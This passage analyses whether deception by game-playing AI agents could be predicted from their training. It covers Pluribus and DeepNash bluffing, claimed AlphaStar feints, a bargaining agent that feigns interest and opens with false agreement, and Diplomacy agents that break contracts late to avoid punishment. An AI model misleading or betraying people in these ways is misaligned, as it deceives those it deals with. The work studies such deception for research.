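Pluribus started from random play and spent eight days on a single 64-core server computing a coarse strategy for the whole game, which would cost about $144 at cloud prices. To make this feasible, it treated similar hands as identical and considered between one and 14 bet sizes at a time. After the first round of betting, it refined the strategy by searching ahead during play. The search accounted for the possibility that each player could switch among four ways of finishing the hand: the coarse strategy and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising.

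Before acting, Pluribus calculated what it would do with every hand it might be holding, balanced those actions as a set, and only then looked up the action for its actual cards. This procedure was meant to stop its bets from revealing the strength of its hand, which a player does by bluffing, or betting with weaker hands as well. Because the procedure must have been in the program before the matches began, it is better evidence of what the designers expected than anything they could have written afterwards.

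The forecast still depended on an analogy with two-player poker, which is a weaker guide to how often an agent would bluff than to what kind of deception it would use. A bluff against five opponents works only if all of them fold. If each folds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the bluff succeeds only about 33% of the time, compared with 80% against a single opponent. Many hands come down to two players after the early folds and then resemble two-player poker, but how often that happens depends on how everyone plays.

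In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. These results show that Pluribus was strong, but they don't show that it played near an equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues' figures for older programs show that a program can lose little to a strong opponent and still be far from equilibrium. A 2009 program called Hyperborean lost only about 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, but a perfect opponent could have taken 441.

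Pluribus bluffed. Carnegie Mellon University published a video of what the caption calls "a massive bluff against pro players", but one hand doesn't show how often it bluffed. Brown and Sandholm report win rates and a few habits. Pluribus often made "donk bets", which means opening a round of betting after ending the previous one with a call. Most players consider this a mistake. If experienced professionals were wrong about such a common bet, their predictions of when Pluribus would bluff would probably have been unreliable too.

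### AlphaStar's feints and where the evidence comes from

Two-player StarCraft II is also a zero-sum game, but AlphaStar's training had no guarantee either. Each player builds an economy and an army, and sees enemy units only where their own units can. The obvious way to deceive an opponent in such a game is the kind of feint that Hendricks and McAfee analysed.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games. Copies of it then played one another in a "league" and learned by reinforcement from winning and losing. Simple self-play can cycle in StarCraft, with strategy A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the league kept old versions as opponents. It also included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the final league ran for 44 days and produced almost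 900 distinct players. League training also penalized agents whenever their choices drifted from those of the imitation model, and rewarded some for following strategies taken from human games.

A related method, in which each agent learns to beat an even mixture of all earlier versions, approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. AlphaStar's league used uneven mixtures, and the penalties changed what the agents were learning to maximise. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the StarCraft programs with experience, and suggest this may be because the programs' training was not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

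The evidence that AlphaStar feinted is thin. *AI Deception* states that AlphaStar's game data show effective feints, and that such abilities helped it defeat 99.8% of active human players. Its only source for the feints is Kelsey Piper's *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (2019), a Vox news article written that January about a demonstration of an early version. The 99.8% figure comes from a later version, which DeepMind trained for longer and in a different league, and reported that autumn. Feints by the January agents can't explain the later agents' ranking unless the later agents also feinted, and *AI Deception* cites no evidence that they did.

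DeepMind's own announcement of the January version, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports no feints, and neither does the main text of the later article. The announcement describes ten wins against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and one loss to MaNa in an exhibition match. It mentions risky early rushes that agents in the league tried and dropped, and agents that sacrificed two flying units to disrupt an opponent's workers. That sacrifice worked by causing damage and didn't require the opponent to believe anything false, though a spectator might call it a diversion.

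DeepMind released the replays of all 11 games, so readers can check the claim. A convincing case would need an army that approached one place and turned back without a serious fight, a defender who moved troops to meet it, and an attack elsewhere that took advantage of the move. An army that turns back may only have met more resistance than expected. Even a careful count would give a poor estimate of the rate, because DeepMind used several different agents in those games.

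If AlphaStar did feint, the habit could have come from the reward, because feints won games, or from the human players it imitated, who feint too. MaNa remarked on its "very human style of gameplay", which fits imitation. Vinyals and colleagues stress that new strategies are hard to find by chance, which also favours imitation, since a feint needs at least a coordinated march and a second attack. The most likely explanation may be that AlphaStar learned the manoeuvre from human games and the reward determined how much of it remained.

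Several comparisons could separate the two causes.

- DeepMind saved an imitation-only version of the later AlphaStar, which ranked above 84% of human players, as well as versions from 27 and 44 days of league training. If the imitation-only version feints as often as the final one in similar positions, imitation is enough to explain it. If feints become more common during league training, the reward is probably responsible.
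- Researchers could continue training against opponents that never react to what their scouts see. Feints would then earn nothing. A habit that depended on the reward should fade, while one that depended on the penalty for leaving human-like play should linger.
- An agent that had never seen human games would be the cleanest test, but the one DeepMind trained was too weak to be informative. In a simplified version of the set-up, it scored 149 on a rating scale where the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scored 418 and the agent with the full use of human data scored 1,540. An agent that bad might not feint even if feints were very profitable.

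There is also some indirect evidence against a strong effect of the reward. *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, a critical commentary, notes that a late version of AlphaStar still seemed weak at scouting and reacting to threats. An opponent who doesn't scout can't fall for a feint, so feints would have brought little reward in training if most of the league played like that. However, opponents who scouted a little and reacted badly might have been easy to fool.

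### DeepNash's bluffs without human examples

DeepNash, DeepMind's agent for the board game Stratego, comes close to providing the missing test because it reached expert level with no human games to copy. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the enemy's pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players reveal them and the weaker one leaves the board. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the Spy, the weakest that can move, captures the 10 if it attacks first.

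Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, could not use CFR in its usual form. It stores numbers for every decision, and Stratego has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states, against 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit hold'em. They used a neural network and a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics, which repeats three steps:

1. Fix a reference strategy for each player and change the reward, so that a player pays for departing from the reference and collects when the opponent does. If π(a) is the probability of the player's move a, π_ref(a) its probability under the reference, and the primes mark the opponent, the new reward is r − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(a′)/π′_ref(a′)). The constant η sets the strength of the pull.
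2. Let both players learn in the changed game, making moves that do better than average more likely, until their strategies stop changing. The pull towards the reference prevents endless cycling.
3. Make the resulting strategies the new reference and start again.

In simple two-player zero-sum games, the sequence of references provably approaches an equilibrium of the original game. At the scale of Stratego, the network only approximates these steps. Perolat and colleagues report that DeepNash reaches an approximate equilibrium, but they say it is infeasible in Stratego to compute a perfect opponent, as Bowling and colleagues did to check Cepheus. The evidence that DeepNash is close to equilibrium is therefore indirect. DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs and 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the Gravon website, where it reached third place.

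Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from those human matches:

- DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece with the value 2, as if it were the 10. The opponent led it to their Spy and attacked, and the Spy was lost to the Scout.
- In another game, DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10 in a way that made the opponent take it for something weaker. They attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.
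- DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it looked like a Spy. A few moves later, this allowed its 7 to capture a 5.

It also hid information in less dramatic ways. In one position it gave no weight to capturing a 6 with its 9, probably because that would have revealed the 9. In another, it was behind by a 7 and an 8 but estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, since most of the opponent's strong pieces had been revealed and none of its own had.

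These bluffs can't be imitations, because DeepNash never trained on human games. Human judgement did shape the project, since Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former world champion, helped find weaknesses in successive versions. DeepNash's success shows that reward and self-play can produce bluffing in a board game where players hide their pieces. That is relevant to AlphaStar but doesn't settle the question there, because StarCraft needs far longer sequences of actions and DeepMind's reward-only StarCraft agent learned very little.

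Perolat and colleagues write that one can "expect the agent to occasionally bluff". As with Cepheus, this expectation was published alongside the results, but the reasoning behind it was much older, and they quote the same remark by von Neumann. They don't report how often DeepNash bluffed, and three selected examples from 50 matches aren't enough to estimate a rate. The team probably made bluffs less frequent by filtering out moves to which the network gave very low probabilities. The filter was meant to remove mistakes, but it would also have removed the rarest bluffs.

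### Verdicts

The table gives what someone could have predicted for each system from its training setup, before training began.

| System | Kind | Rate | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Certain. An equilibrium of limit hold'em includes bluffs, and the method approaches one. | Not without doing the whole calculation, and other equilibria might differ. | In outline: weak hands that can make better ones fold. Experts got some specific decisions wrong. |
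| Libratus | Almost certain, for the same reasons, with some allowance for approximation. | No. It also depended on how the program simplified the game. | In outline, as for Cepheus. |
| Pluribus | Very likely, by analogy with two-player poker. Its balancing procedure shows that the designers planned for it. | No. Theory didn't even identify a target strategy. | Only roughly, since it depended on how many opponents were left and how they played. |
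| AlphaStar | Plausible, given the hidden map and the human games. The evidence that it happened is one news article. | No, and nobody has published a count. | No, beyond the general point that a feint needs an opponent who is watching. |
| DeepNash | Very likely. Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game of hidden pieces, and the method aims at equilibrium. | No, and the published examples don't reveal it. | In outline: pieces that the opponent has not yet identified. The particular disguises were not predictable. |

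## Feigned interest in a bargaining task, 2017

The poker, StarCraft and Stratego agents misled opponents through their moves, in games where one side's gain was usually the other's loss. The players in *Deal or No Deal?* negotiated in English, and both could gain from a deal. Lewis and colleagues, at Facebook (now Meta) and the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to see whether a neural network could learn to negotiate from examples and practice, without anyone writing a strategy for it.

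### The task and the training

Two players have to divide five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, that both can see. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole collection. The values are random, but every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. They exchange messages until one declares a deal, and then each separately states the division. Both score zero if their statements differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

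Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the 5,808 example dialogues. They earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. They reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

The agent's strategy came from three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The network learned to predict the dialogues word by word, knowing only one player's values. It learned both sides' messages, so it could later simulate a partner.
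2. **Reinforcement learning.** One copy of the network practised on a second copy and learned from its own scores. The team froze the second copy, because when both learned, their messages drifted away from human language. The practice lasted 4,086 dialogues, with some further imitation mixed in.
3. **Planning.** Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates and simulated five complete continuations of the dialogue for each. It sent the candidate with the highest average score.

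Unlike an opponent in ordinary self-play, the frozen partner could not learn to be suspicious, however often the agent misled it.

### The worthless books

The dialogue in which the agent gave up worthless books used these values:

| Item | Number | Value of each to the agent | Value of each to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agent opened by demanding everything but the ball. The human refused, saying that the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then said that it needed the hats and that the human could have the rest, and the human accepted. The agent scored 2 × 5 = 10 and the human scored 4 × 1 + 2 = 6.

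Each player has to guess the other's values from what they ask for, so giving up the books can look like a concession. A human who thought the first demand was sincere would believe the agent wanted the books, and might feel that the agent deserved something in return for them.

### What the rules implied

The setup made this tactic worth trying. Each agent's values were hidden from its partner, messages did not directly affect the score, and the reward counted only the agent's own points. The rules guaranteed that any item worthless to the agent was worth something to its partner, so an agent with a worthless item could always pretend that giving it up was a concession. Each negotiation stood alone, so the agent had no reputation to protect.

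Researchers had already analysed the tactic. In 2016, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, calculated how a negotiator should lie about preferences while appearing fair. Lewis and colleagues based their task on a 2015 study that Gratch had co-written.

An example from the 2016 paper involves three apples and three oranges. One person values every piece of fruit at $5. The other values apples at $10 each and doesn't want oranges. If both are honest, they can each get $20 by giving the first person the oranges and one apple. But if the second person claims to like both fruits equally, trading all the oranges for all the apples looks like an even split. The liar then gets $30, which is $10 more than from being honest, and the other person gets $15.

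Gratch and colleagues then compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two people's rankings of five items. If the liar knew the partner's ranking and the partner was truthful, "it never hurts to lie". When the liar first had to learn the ranking by asking questions and answering some in return, honesty sometimes did better, depending on how many questions came before the offer. The Facebook agent was in this harder position, since it didn't know its partner's values.

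They also tested the lie on 75 people, using an imagined negotiation that always ended in the same offer and varied only in what the other side had said about its preferences. Of the participants, 88% accepted the liar's offer and 58% accepted the honest negotiator's. The same year, Nazari and Gratch found in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations* that the model also described how dishonest people won in real face-to-face negotiations.

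Someone who had read this work could therefore have predicted feigned interest as a likely result of the Facebook training before it began. They could also have predicted that it would occur when the agent's partner wanted something the agent did not value. They could not have been certain, because a learner does not always find a behaviour that would be rewarded. They also could not have calculated how often the agent would feign interest, because that depended on how the simulated partner reacted to concessions.

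There is less evidence about what the designers expected. Lewis and colleagues wrote in the finished paper that a deceptive message is improbable under honest human data but "may achieve high reward". This shows that they understood the mechanism by then, but it doesn't show that they had predicted the result.

Their public comments also came afterwards. Facebook's announcement described the tactic as one "that people use regularly" and stressed that the researchers had not programmed it. Dhruv Batra, one of the team, said in an interview carried by Techyes that no human had programmed the strategy, and compared it to the basics of game theory.

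### Exploiting the simulated partner

Other habits were harder to foresee. The agent often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. It also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the second habit came from the human dialogues, where messages that began with "I agree" tended to come at the end of the bargaining. The simulated partner had learned this pattern, so words of agreement probably made it more likely to accept whatever followed.

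People found the false agreements frustrating, and they often preferred scoring nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent. In the results below, failed negotiations score zero.

| Agent | Average score with the imitation model | Deals with the imitation model | Average score with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
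| With planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The agent that used both methods did best against the simulated partner, but the tactics that had worked in training did not help it with people, and it made the fewest deals with them. It averaged 8.0 points in the deals it made, but so many negotiations failed that its overall score was slightly below that of the imitation model it started from.

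It was easier to predict that the agent would find some weakness in its frozen partner than to predict these particular habits. Before the reinforcement learning began, the team could have checked how often "I agree" ended a negotiation in the human dialogues. They could also have repeated one demand to the imitation model and counted how often it gave in, but they would have needed to think of those tests.

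In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), Chawla, Wu and colleagues examined this weakness by repeating the training with different partners. They argue that the imitation model was too agreeable because about 80% of the dialogues it had learned from ended in a deal. In one of their examples, it accepted two books that were worth nothing to it and scored 0, while the trained agent scored 8. When two copies of the trained agent met, they kept stating their demands and got stuck.

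Chawla and colleagues then trained a new agent against a frozen copy of the stubborn one, and gave both sides zero if a dialogue reached 20 messages. The new agent's reward was still only its own score. Each agent then negotiated with people about 100 times. The new agent's negotiations failed 9.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the agent trained on the imitation model. Its human partners also scored more, averaging 6.2 points instead of 4.7. Someone forecasting from the reward alone would have expected the two agents to behave the same. The researchers didn't count feigned interest, so the study can't show whether training against a tougher partner makes an agent more honest or only more willing to compromise.

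### Was it deception?

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but no count. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because people who haggle often open by asking for nearly everything. A network that had learned to open this way, and whose demands depended little on its own values, would sometimes ask for items worth nothing to it and later drop them. In the dialogue about the books, the agent never said that it valued them. The only statement that contradicted the speaker's own values came from the human, to whom the ball was worth 2 points.

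It isn't clear that the first demand helped either. The agent's second offer was honest, and the human might have accepted it at the start. No other division would have left the lower scorer with more than 5 points, so two honest players might well have chosen the same deal, though they might also have preferred to take one hat each and score 5 and 8. In another published dialogue, the agent didn't feign interest in anything. It opened by offering the human three balls it didn't want and asking for the items it did, and that negotiation also ended 10 to 6.

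Chawla and colleagues' findings raise a further doubt, since the agent had little need to disguise its concessions if the simulated partner would accept almost anything. Planning also may not have identified the feint reliably, because it scored each message using only five simulated dialogues. If scores typically varied by 3 points between simulations, the average of five would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, enough to hide a small advantage from asking for the books.

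The tactic may also have come from the data. According to *Facebook built an AI system that learned to lie*, a news report reposted by Stare Into The Lights My Pretties, the company did not know whether the system had copied the tactic from people or found it by accident. *AI Deception* nevertheless presents the case as a learned plan to feign interest and then pretend to compromise.

Comparing the four agents in the table could have tested this claim. If reward produced the feint, the agents with reinforcement learning or planning should ask for worthless items more often than the imitation model, even after allowing for their larger demands in general, and especially when a later concession is likely to win something. Negotiations that include the feint should also end with higher scores than similar ones without it. Lewis and colleagues published none of these comparisons. It was reasonable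 to predict feigned interest from the rules, but the evidence that training produced it consists of selected examples.

### Later agents that hid their preferences

*AI Deception* pairs the Facebook study with *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues, 2023). The journal version, *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), describes a game without words. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, losing a point for each step. A seller watches, guesses which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second round.

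Suppose the apple is one step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is nine steps away and worth 9.5. Fetching the orange earns 0.5 and fetching the apple loses 0.5, so a buyer who thought only about the first round would take the orange. But that would show the seller that the orange is worth at least about 9 to the buyer, and the seller would then charge almost that much for the next one. A buyer who anticipates this takes the apple, giving up one point now to get a cheaper orange later.

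The deception works on a seller who assumes the buyer's choice reflects a real preference. Sellers who expect deception ignore the choice when the chosen fruit is very close, so even a more sophisticated buyer can do little to mislead them. Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to conflicting interests combined with the ability to model the other player.

Alon and colleagues gave the AI buyer in this game a model of the seller, and the buyer calculated its best choice from that model. *AI Deception* states that the AI "learned to deceive", which is loose wording because the buyer didn't discover the trick by trial and error. Anyone with the same rules and model could have done the calculation first, and would have known exactly when the buyer would mislead and with what probability. The Facebook agent's behavior couldn't have been predicted that precisely, because its partner was a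 neural network trained on human conversation.

The rate of deception is difficult to measure even after the fact. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose language models the Facebook bargaining task and three persuasion tasks. Another language model judged about 40% of messages in the bargaining task to be deceptive, the highest share of the four. The researchers also estimated how far each conversation had moved the listener's beliefs from the truth. This measure agreed better with human ratings of deception, and the bargaining task scored lowest on it. Telling the models to maximise their own score made them mislead the listener less in this task, although the incentive alone would suggest the opposite.

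## Diplomacy agents free to break agreements, 2022

In the Facebook bargaining task, players could mislead each other about what they wanted, but going back on a deal left both with zero points. In the board game Diplomacy, a player can agree to one move, make another, and gain from it. DeepMind used the game to study when breaking agreements helps an agent and what might discourage it.

### The game

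Allan Calhamer published Diplomacy in 1959. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player can maintain one army or fleet for each centre they own. A player who owns 18 wins. The surviving players can also agree to a draw, which happens in about half of games.

Every turn begins with talks, mostly in private between two players. Then all the players secretly write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. The game has no dice and everyone can see every unit, so the only things a player doesn't know are what the others have said to one another and what they are about to do.

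All units are equally strong, and if two try to enter the same province, neither gets in. But instead of moving, a unit can support another, including another player's, and the side with more units wins. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy and Germany sends one there from Munich. The two block each other unless a second French army, in Marseilles, supports the first. Italy can cancel that support by attacking Marseilles. Germany therefore needs Italy's help to keep France out, and must rely on Italy's promise when writing its own orders.

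But players in Diplomacy may issue any legal order, regardless of what they have said. Two allies can both gain at the expense of the other five players, but only one can win outright, so each may eventually have a reason to attack the other. The rules alone therefore imply that false promises will sometimes benefit the player who makes them. People had also been making and breaking promises in the game for decades before anyone trained an agent on it.

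### How people lie in Diplomacy

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 online games containing 145,000 messages. They treated two players as friends if they repeatedly supported each other's units. A friendship that had lasted two turns had a 35% chance of ending, while the chance of betrayal was 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten turns or more. In one game, Austria called Germany's plan for a joint campaign perfect, thanked Germany warmly, and immediately invaded German territory.

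The timing of these betrayals was hard to predict, even from the players' messages. Niculae and colleagues trained a statistical model to distinguish friendships that would end in betrayal from similar ones that lasted. Future betrayers tended to be more positive than other players and to say less about future plans. The model was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for chance. It did not use the positions on the map, though these might have improved its predictions.

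Players lie outright about their moves less often than the betrayal figures might suggest. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues released a dataset of twelve games in which the players had marked whether each message contained a lie. According to *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which reanalyses the dataset, fewer than 1.7% of messages were deceptive about moves. At that rate, a game with 515 messages, the median in the games that Niculae and colleagues studied, would contain fewer than nine such messages, though a single well-timed lie can be enough to ruin an ally.

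Leading players say that most top players avoid lying during a game, because a known traitor struggles to find new allies and reputations carry over between tournaments. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that some top players deceive deliberately without saying anything untrue. It also distinguishes lies from broken commitments, though a player who attacks an ally and then falsely claims to have typed the wrong order has done both.

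Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed, so Peskov and colleagues had to ask the players. Broken commitments are easier to count, because one can compare the promise with the orders that followed. A computer can do this if players make their promises in a fixed format.

### Agents that keep their contracts

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) replaced conversation with such a format. They started with agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained to play without communicating. Those agents first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by reinforcement learning. A program repeatedly sampled possible orders, simulated the other players' orders, and trained the agent to prefer the orders with the best estimated chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues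 left the agents' neural networks unchanged and added procedures for negotiating.

Their agents negotiate contracts between two players. A contract limits the orders each of them may give on the coming turn, after which it expires. The researchers tested two protocols for reaching one:

- **Mutual Proposal.** The only contract available is peace. Neither player may try to enter a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.
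- **Propose-Choose.** Each player may offer every other player one contract, which specifies the orders for all of both players' units. Each player then picks one contract from those it has offered or received. Two players have an agreement only if they pick the same contract.

The basic agents, called Baseline Negotiators, always keep their contracts. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, and proposes it if peace gives the agent a better chance of winning. Under Propose-Choose, the agent looks for a contract that benefits both players, because a one-sided offer is unlikely to be picked. It scores each contract by

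(d₁ − n₁) × (d₂ − n₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two players' chances of winning with the contract, and n₁ and n₂ are their chances without it. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory for dividing the gains from a deal. Suppose each player has a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises the chances to 16% and 11% scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 13% scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the agent prefers the more equal contract.

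Under Propose-Choose, Baseline Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate. Under Mutual Proposal, they won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of players who could negotiate.

### Agents that break them

Kramár and colleagues then removed the assumption that contracts were binding. They wrote two kinds of agent that sign contracts exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does but may break them.

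A Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had never signed a contract. It benefits from its partner's trust without trying to exploit it. The partner is still keeping the contract, and may have left a border undefended because it expected peace.

A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and simulates the next turn on that basis. It looks for the best orders that keep the contract and the best orders without that restriction. It breaks the contract if doing so gives even a slightly higher estimated chance of winning.

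The researchers ran 10,000 games for each possible mix of deviators and Baseline Negotiators. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. If every game had one winner, a lone deviator that won three times as often as each of its six opponents would win a third of all games.

These agents broke commitments, but it is less clear that they were strategically dishonest. Their opponents did form false expectations, because Baseline Negotiators assume when planning that others will keep their contracts. But the Simple Deviator broke contracts because the researchers programmed it to, and it would have continued even if it had lost every game. The Conditional Deviator comes closer to strategic dishonesty, because it breaks a contract only when it calculates that doing so will help. Both show how much an agent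 could gain by making false promises, and therefore what training might reward, but they don't show that an agent would learn to make such promises through training.

### Punishing a broken contract

Baseline Negotiators are easy to exploit because they sign a new contract with a player who broke the last one. Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Both start when another player breaks a contract with the agent and last for the rest of the game.

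Binary Negotiators stop making agreements with an agent that has broken one. This considerably reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, and in some mixes of players the Binary Negotiators won more often. When there were only a few Binary Negotiators, deviators could still have the advantage.

Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the offender lose. A Baseline Negotiator picks the orders that maximise its own estimated chance of winning, V₁. After a betrayal, a Sanctioning Agent maximises

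V₁ − αV₂,

where V₂ is the offender's chance of winning and α determines how much the agent cares about reducing it. The researchers set α to 1, so lowering the offender's chance by one percentage point counts as much as raising the agent's own by one.

For instance, suppose one set of orders would give the agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 30%, while another would give the agent 18% and the offender 15%. A Baseline Negotiator would choose the first set. A Sanctioning Agent would choose the second, because 18 − 15 is greater than 20 − 30. It would lower its own chance by 2 percentage points to lower the offender's by 15.

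When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents. The deviators would break a contract early in the game for a tiny gain, then face retaliation for the rest of it. A deviator that waited longer before breaking a contract might do better against these opponents.

### The Learned Deviator

Kramár and colleagues built one, called the Learned Deviator. It keeps every contract until a turn when two conditions hold, and from then on behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

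The first condition is that breaking the contract raises the agent's estimated chance of winning by more than some threshold. The second is that the other players' ability to retaliate is below another threshold. To measure this ability, the agent finds the contract partner most likely to win. It then takes the smaller of that partner's chance of winning and the combined chances of all the players except itself and that partner.

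The measure is therefore low in two situations. If the Learned Deviator has a 55% chance of winning, its strongest partner 5% and the other players together 40%, the measure is 5%, because no partner is strong enough to do much harm. The measure is also 5% if the Learned Deviator has a 45% chance, its partner 50% and the other players together 5%, because the partner is already its only serious rival and would be trying to stop it anyway.

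The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games for each pair. The best versions rarely broke a contract:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal, in turns | 101 | 110 |
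| Share of games with a betrayal that the Learned Deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The win rate of about 53% does not show how much betrayal helped, because the Learned Deviator waited for favourable positions and might have won many of those games without breaking a contract. The advantage over all games is a better measure, and it was tiny. It may even be an overestimate. With one winner per game, 40,000 games would give the 1.7% figure a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and choosing the best of many threshold pairs tends to favour pairs that did well by chance.

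The share of contracts honoured can also mislead, because an agent can sign many contracts in a hundred turns. An agent that signed 100 contracts per game and broke one in every fifth game would honour 99.8% of them, but its opponents would see a betrayal in 20% of games. Kramár and colleagues say that the Learned Deviator broke agreements in only a few games. Anyone predicting a rate of dishonesty has to specify whether it is per contract, per message or per game.

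### The same game with different opponents

The gain from betrayal depended heavily on whether opponents punished it, even though the rules and the reward stayed the same. If all seven players kept their contracts, each would win about 14.3% of games. A lone deviator that won three times as often as each Baseline Negotiator would win 33.3%, a gain of 19 percentage points. Against Sanctioning Agents, the Learned Deviator's 1.7% advantage corresponds to winning about 14.5% of games, a gain of 0.2 points.

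Kramár and colleagues did not tune a Learned Deviator against Baseline Negotiators, but one tuned that way would probably break agreements early, because Baseline Negotiators never retaliate and so give it little reason to wait. Someone who knew only the rules and the reward could have predicted that breaking agreements would sometimes help an agent, but not whether the best agent would break them constantly or almost never. Chawla and colleagues' bargaining agents had also behaved differently under the same reward when their training partners changed.

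Once the opponents are known, the theory of repeated games gives a better forecast. It predicts that betrayal will come late, when little time remains for punishment, and the agents did betray late. The theory does not predict the 99.8% figure, which depends on how often a profitable and safe opportunity arises on the Diplomacy board. The researchers had to play tens of thousands of games to measure it.

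Kramár and colleagues found it striking that the Learned Deviator resembled human players who keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. They suggest that Diplomacy rewards this strategy, so both people and agents arrive at it. The resemblance supports this explanation less than it appears to, because the researchers had designed the Learned Deviator to decide whether to betray based only on the immediate gain and the risk of retaliation. Tuning determined how large the gain and how small the risk had to be. The researchers therefore chose the kind of dishonesty and largely specified when it would occur, while tuning mainly determined how often.

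The frozen networks also limit the result. The agents had learned their moves in games without communication, so they had never practised guarding against a false ally or using a peace agreement to draw an army away from a border. Sanctioning Agents keep signing contracts with anyone who has not yet betrayed them, even near the end of the game. Players who could learn might become suspicious late in the game, which could make earlier betrayals more attractive.

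Learning agents might also stop punishing. Punishing an offender lowers the punisher's own chance of winning, while other players benefit from the offender's defeat. Kramár and colleagues found that if Sanctioning Agents could break contracts themselves or stop punishing, the population was close to an equilibrium but not at one. If every agent kept its contracts, Sanctioning Agents and Baseline Negotiators would behave identically, so the results of those games would not reinforce punishing. Once enough agents had stopped punishing, breaking contracts would be advantageous again. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that cooperation could erode in this way, and suggest that agents may need to meet the same opponents over several games or keep track of reputations.

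## Cicero, 2022: an agent designed to be honest, and the dispute over its record

DeepMind's negotiating agents could only sign contracts in a fixed format. Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played Diplomacy with people in ordinary English, and its designers tried to make its messages match the moves it was about to make. They knew from earlier work how such agents could mislead, as Noam Brown had helped build Libratus and Pluribus, and Mike Lewis had led the Facebook bargaining study. Meta presented Cicero as largely honest, but a year later *AI Deception* described it as "an expert liar".

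### From a plan to a message

Cicero had two main parts, a language model that wrote messages and a planner that chose orders for its units. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the "intent" that connected them, which was the set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the language model might write a request for that help.

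During each turn, Cicero repeated this cycle:

1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner chose the best orders for Cicero against those predictions. It also picked orders for the other player, choosing whichever plausible ones would help Cicero most. Together these made up the intent.
3. The language model wrote candidate messages to fit the intent.
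4. Filters removed unsuitable candidates, and Cicero sent one of the rest.
5. After sending or receiving any message, Cicero planned again from the start. When the time for talking ran out, it played its latest orders.

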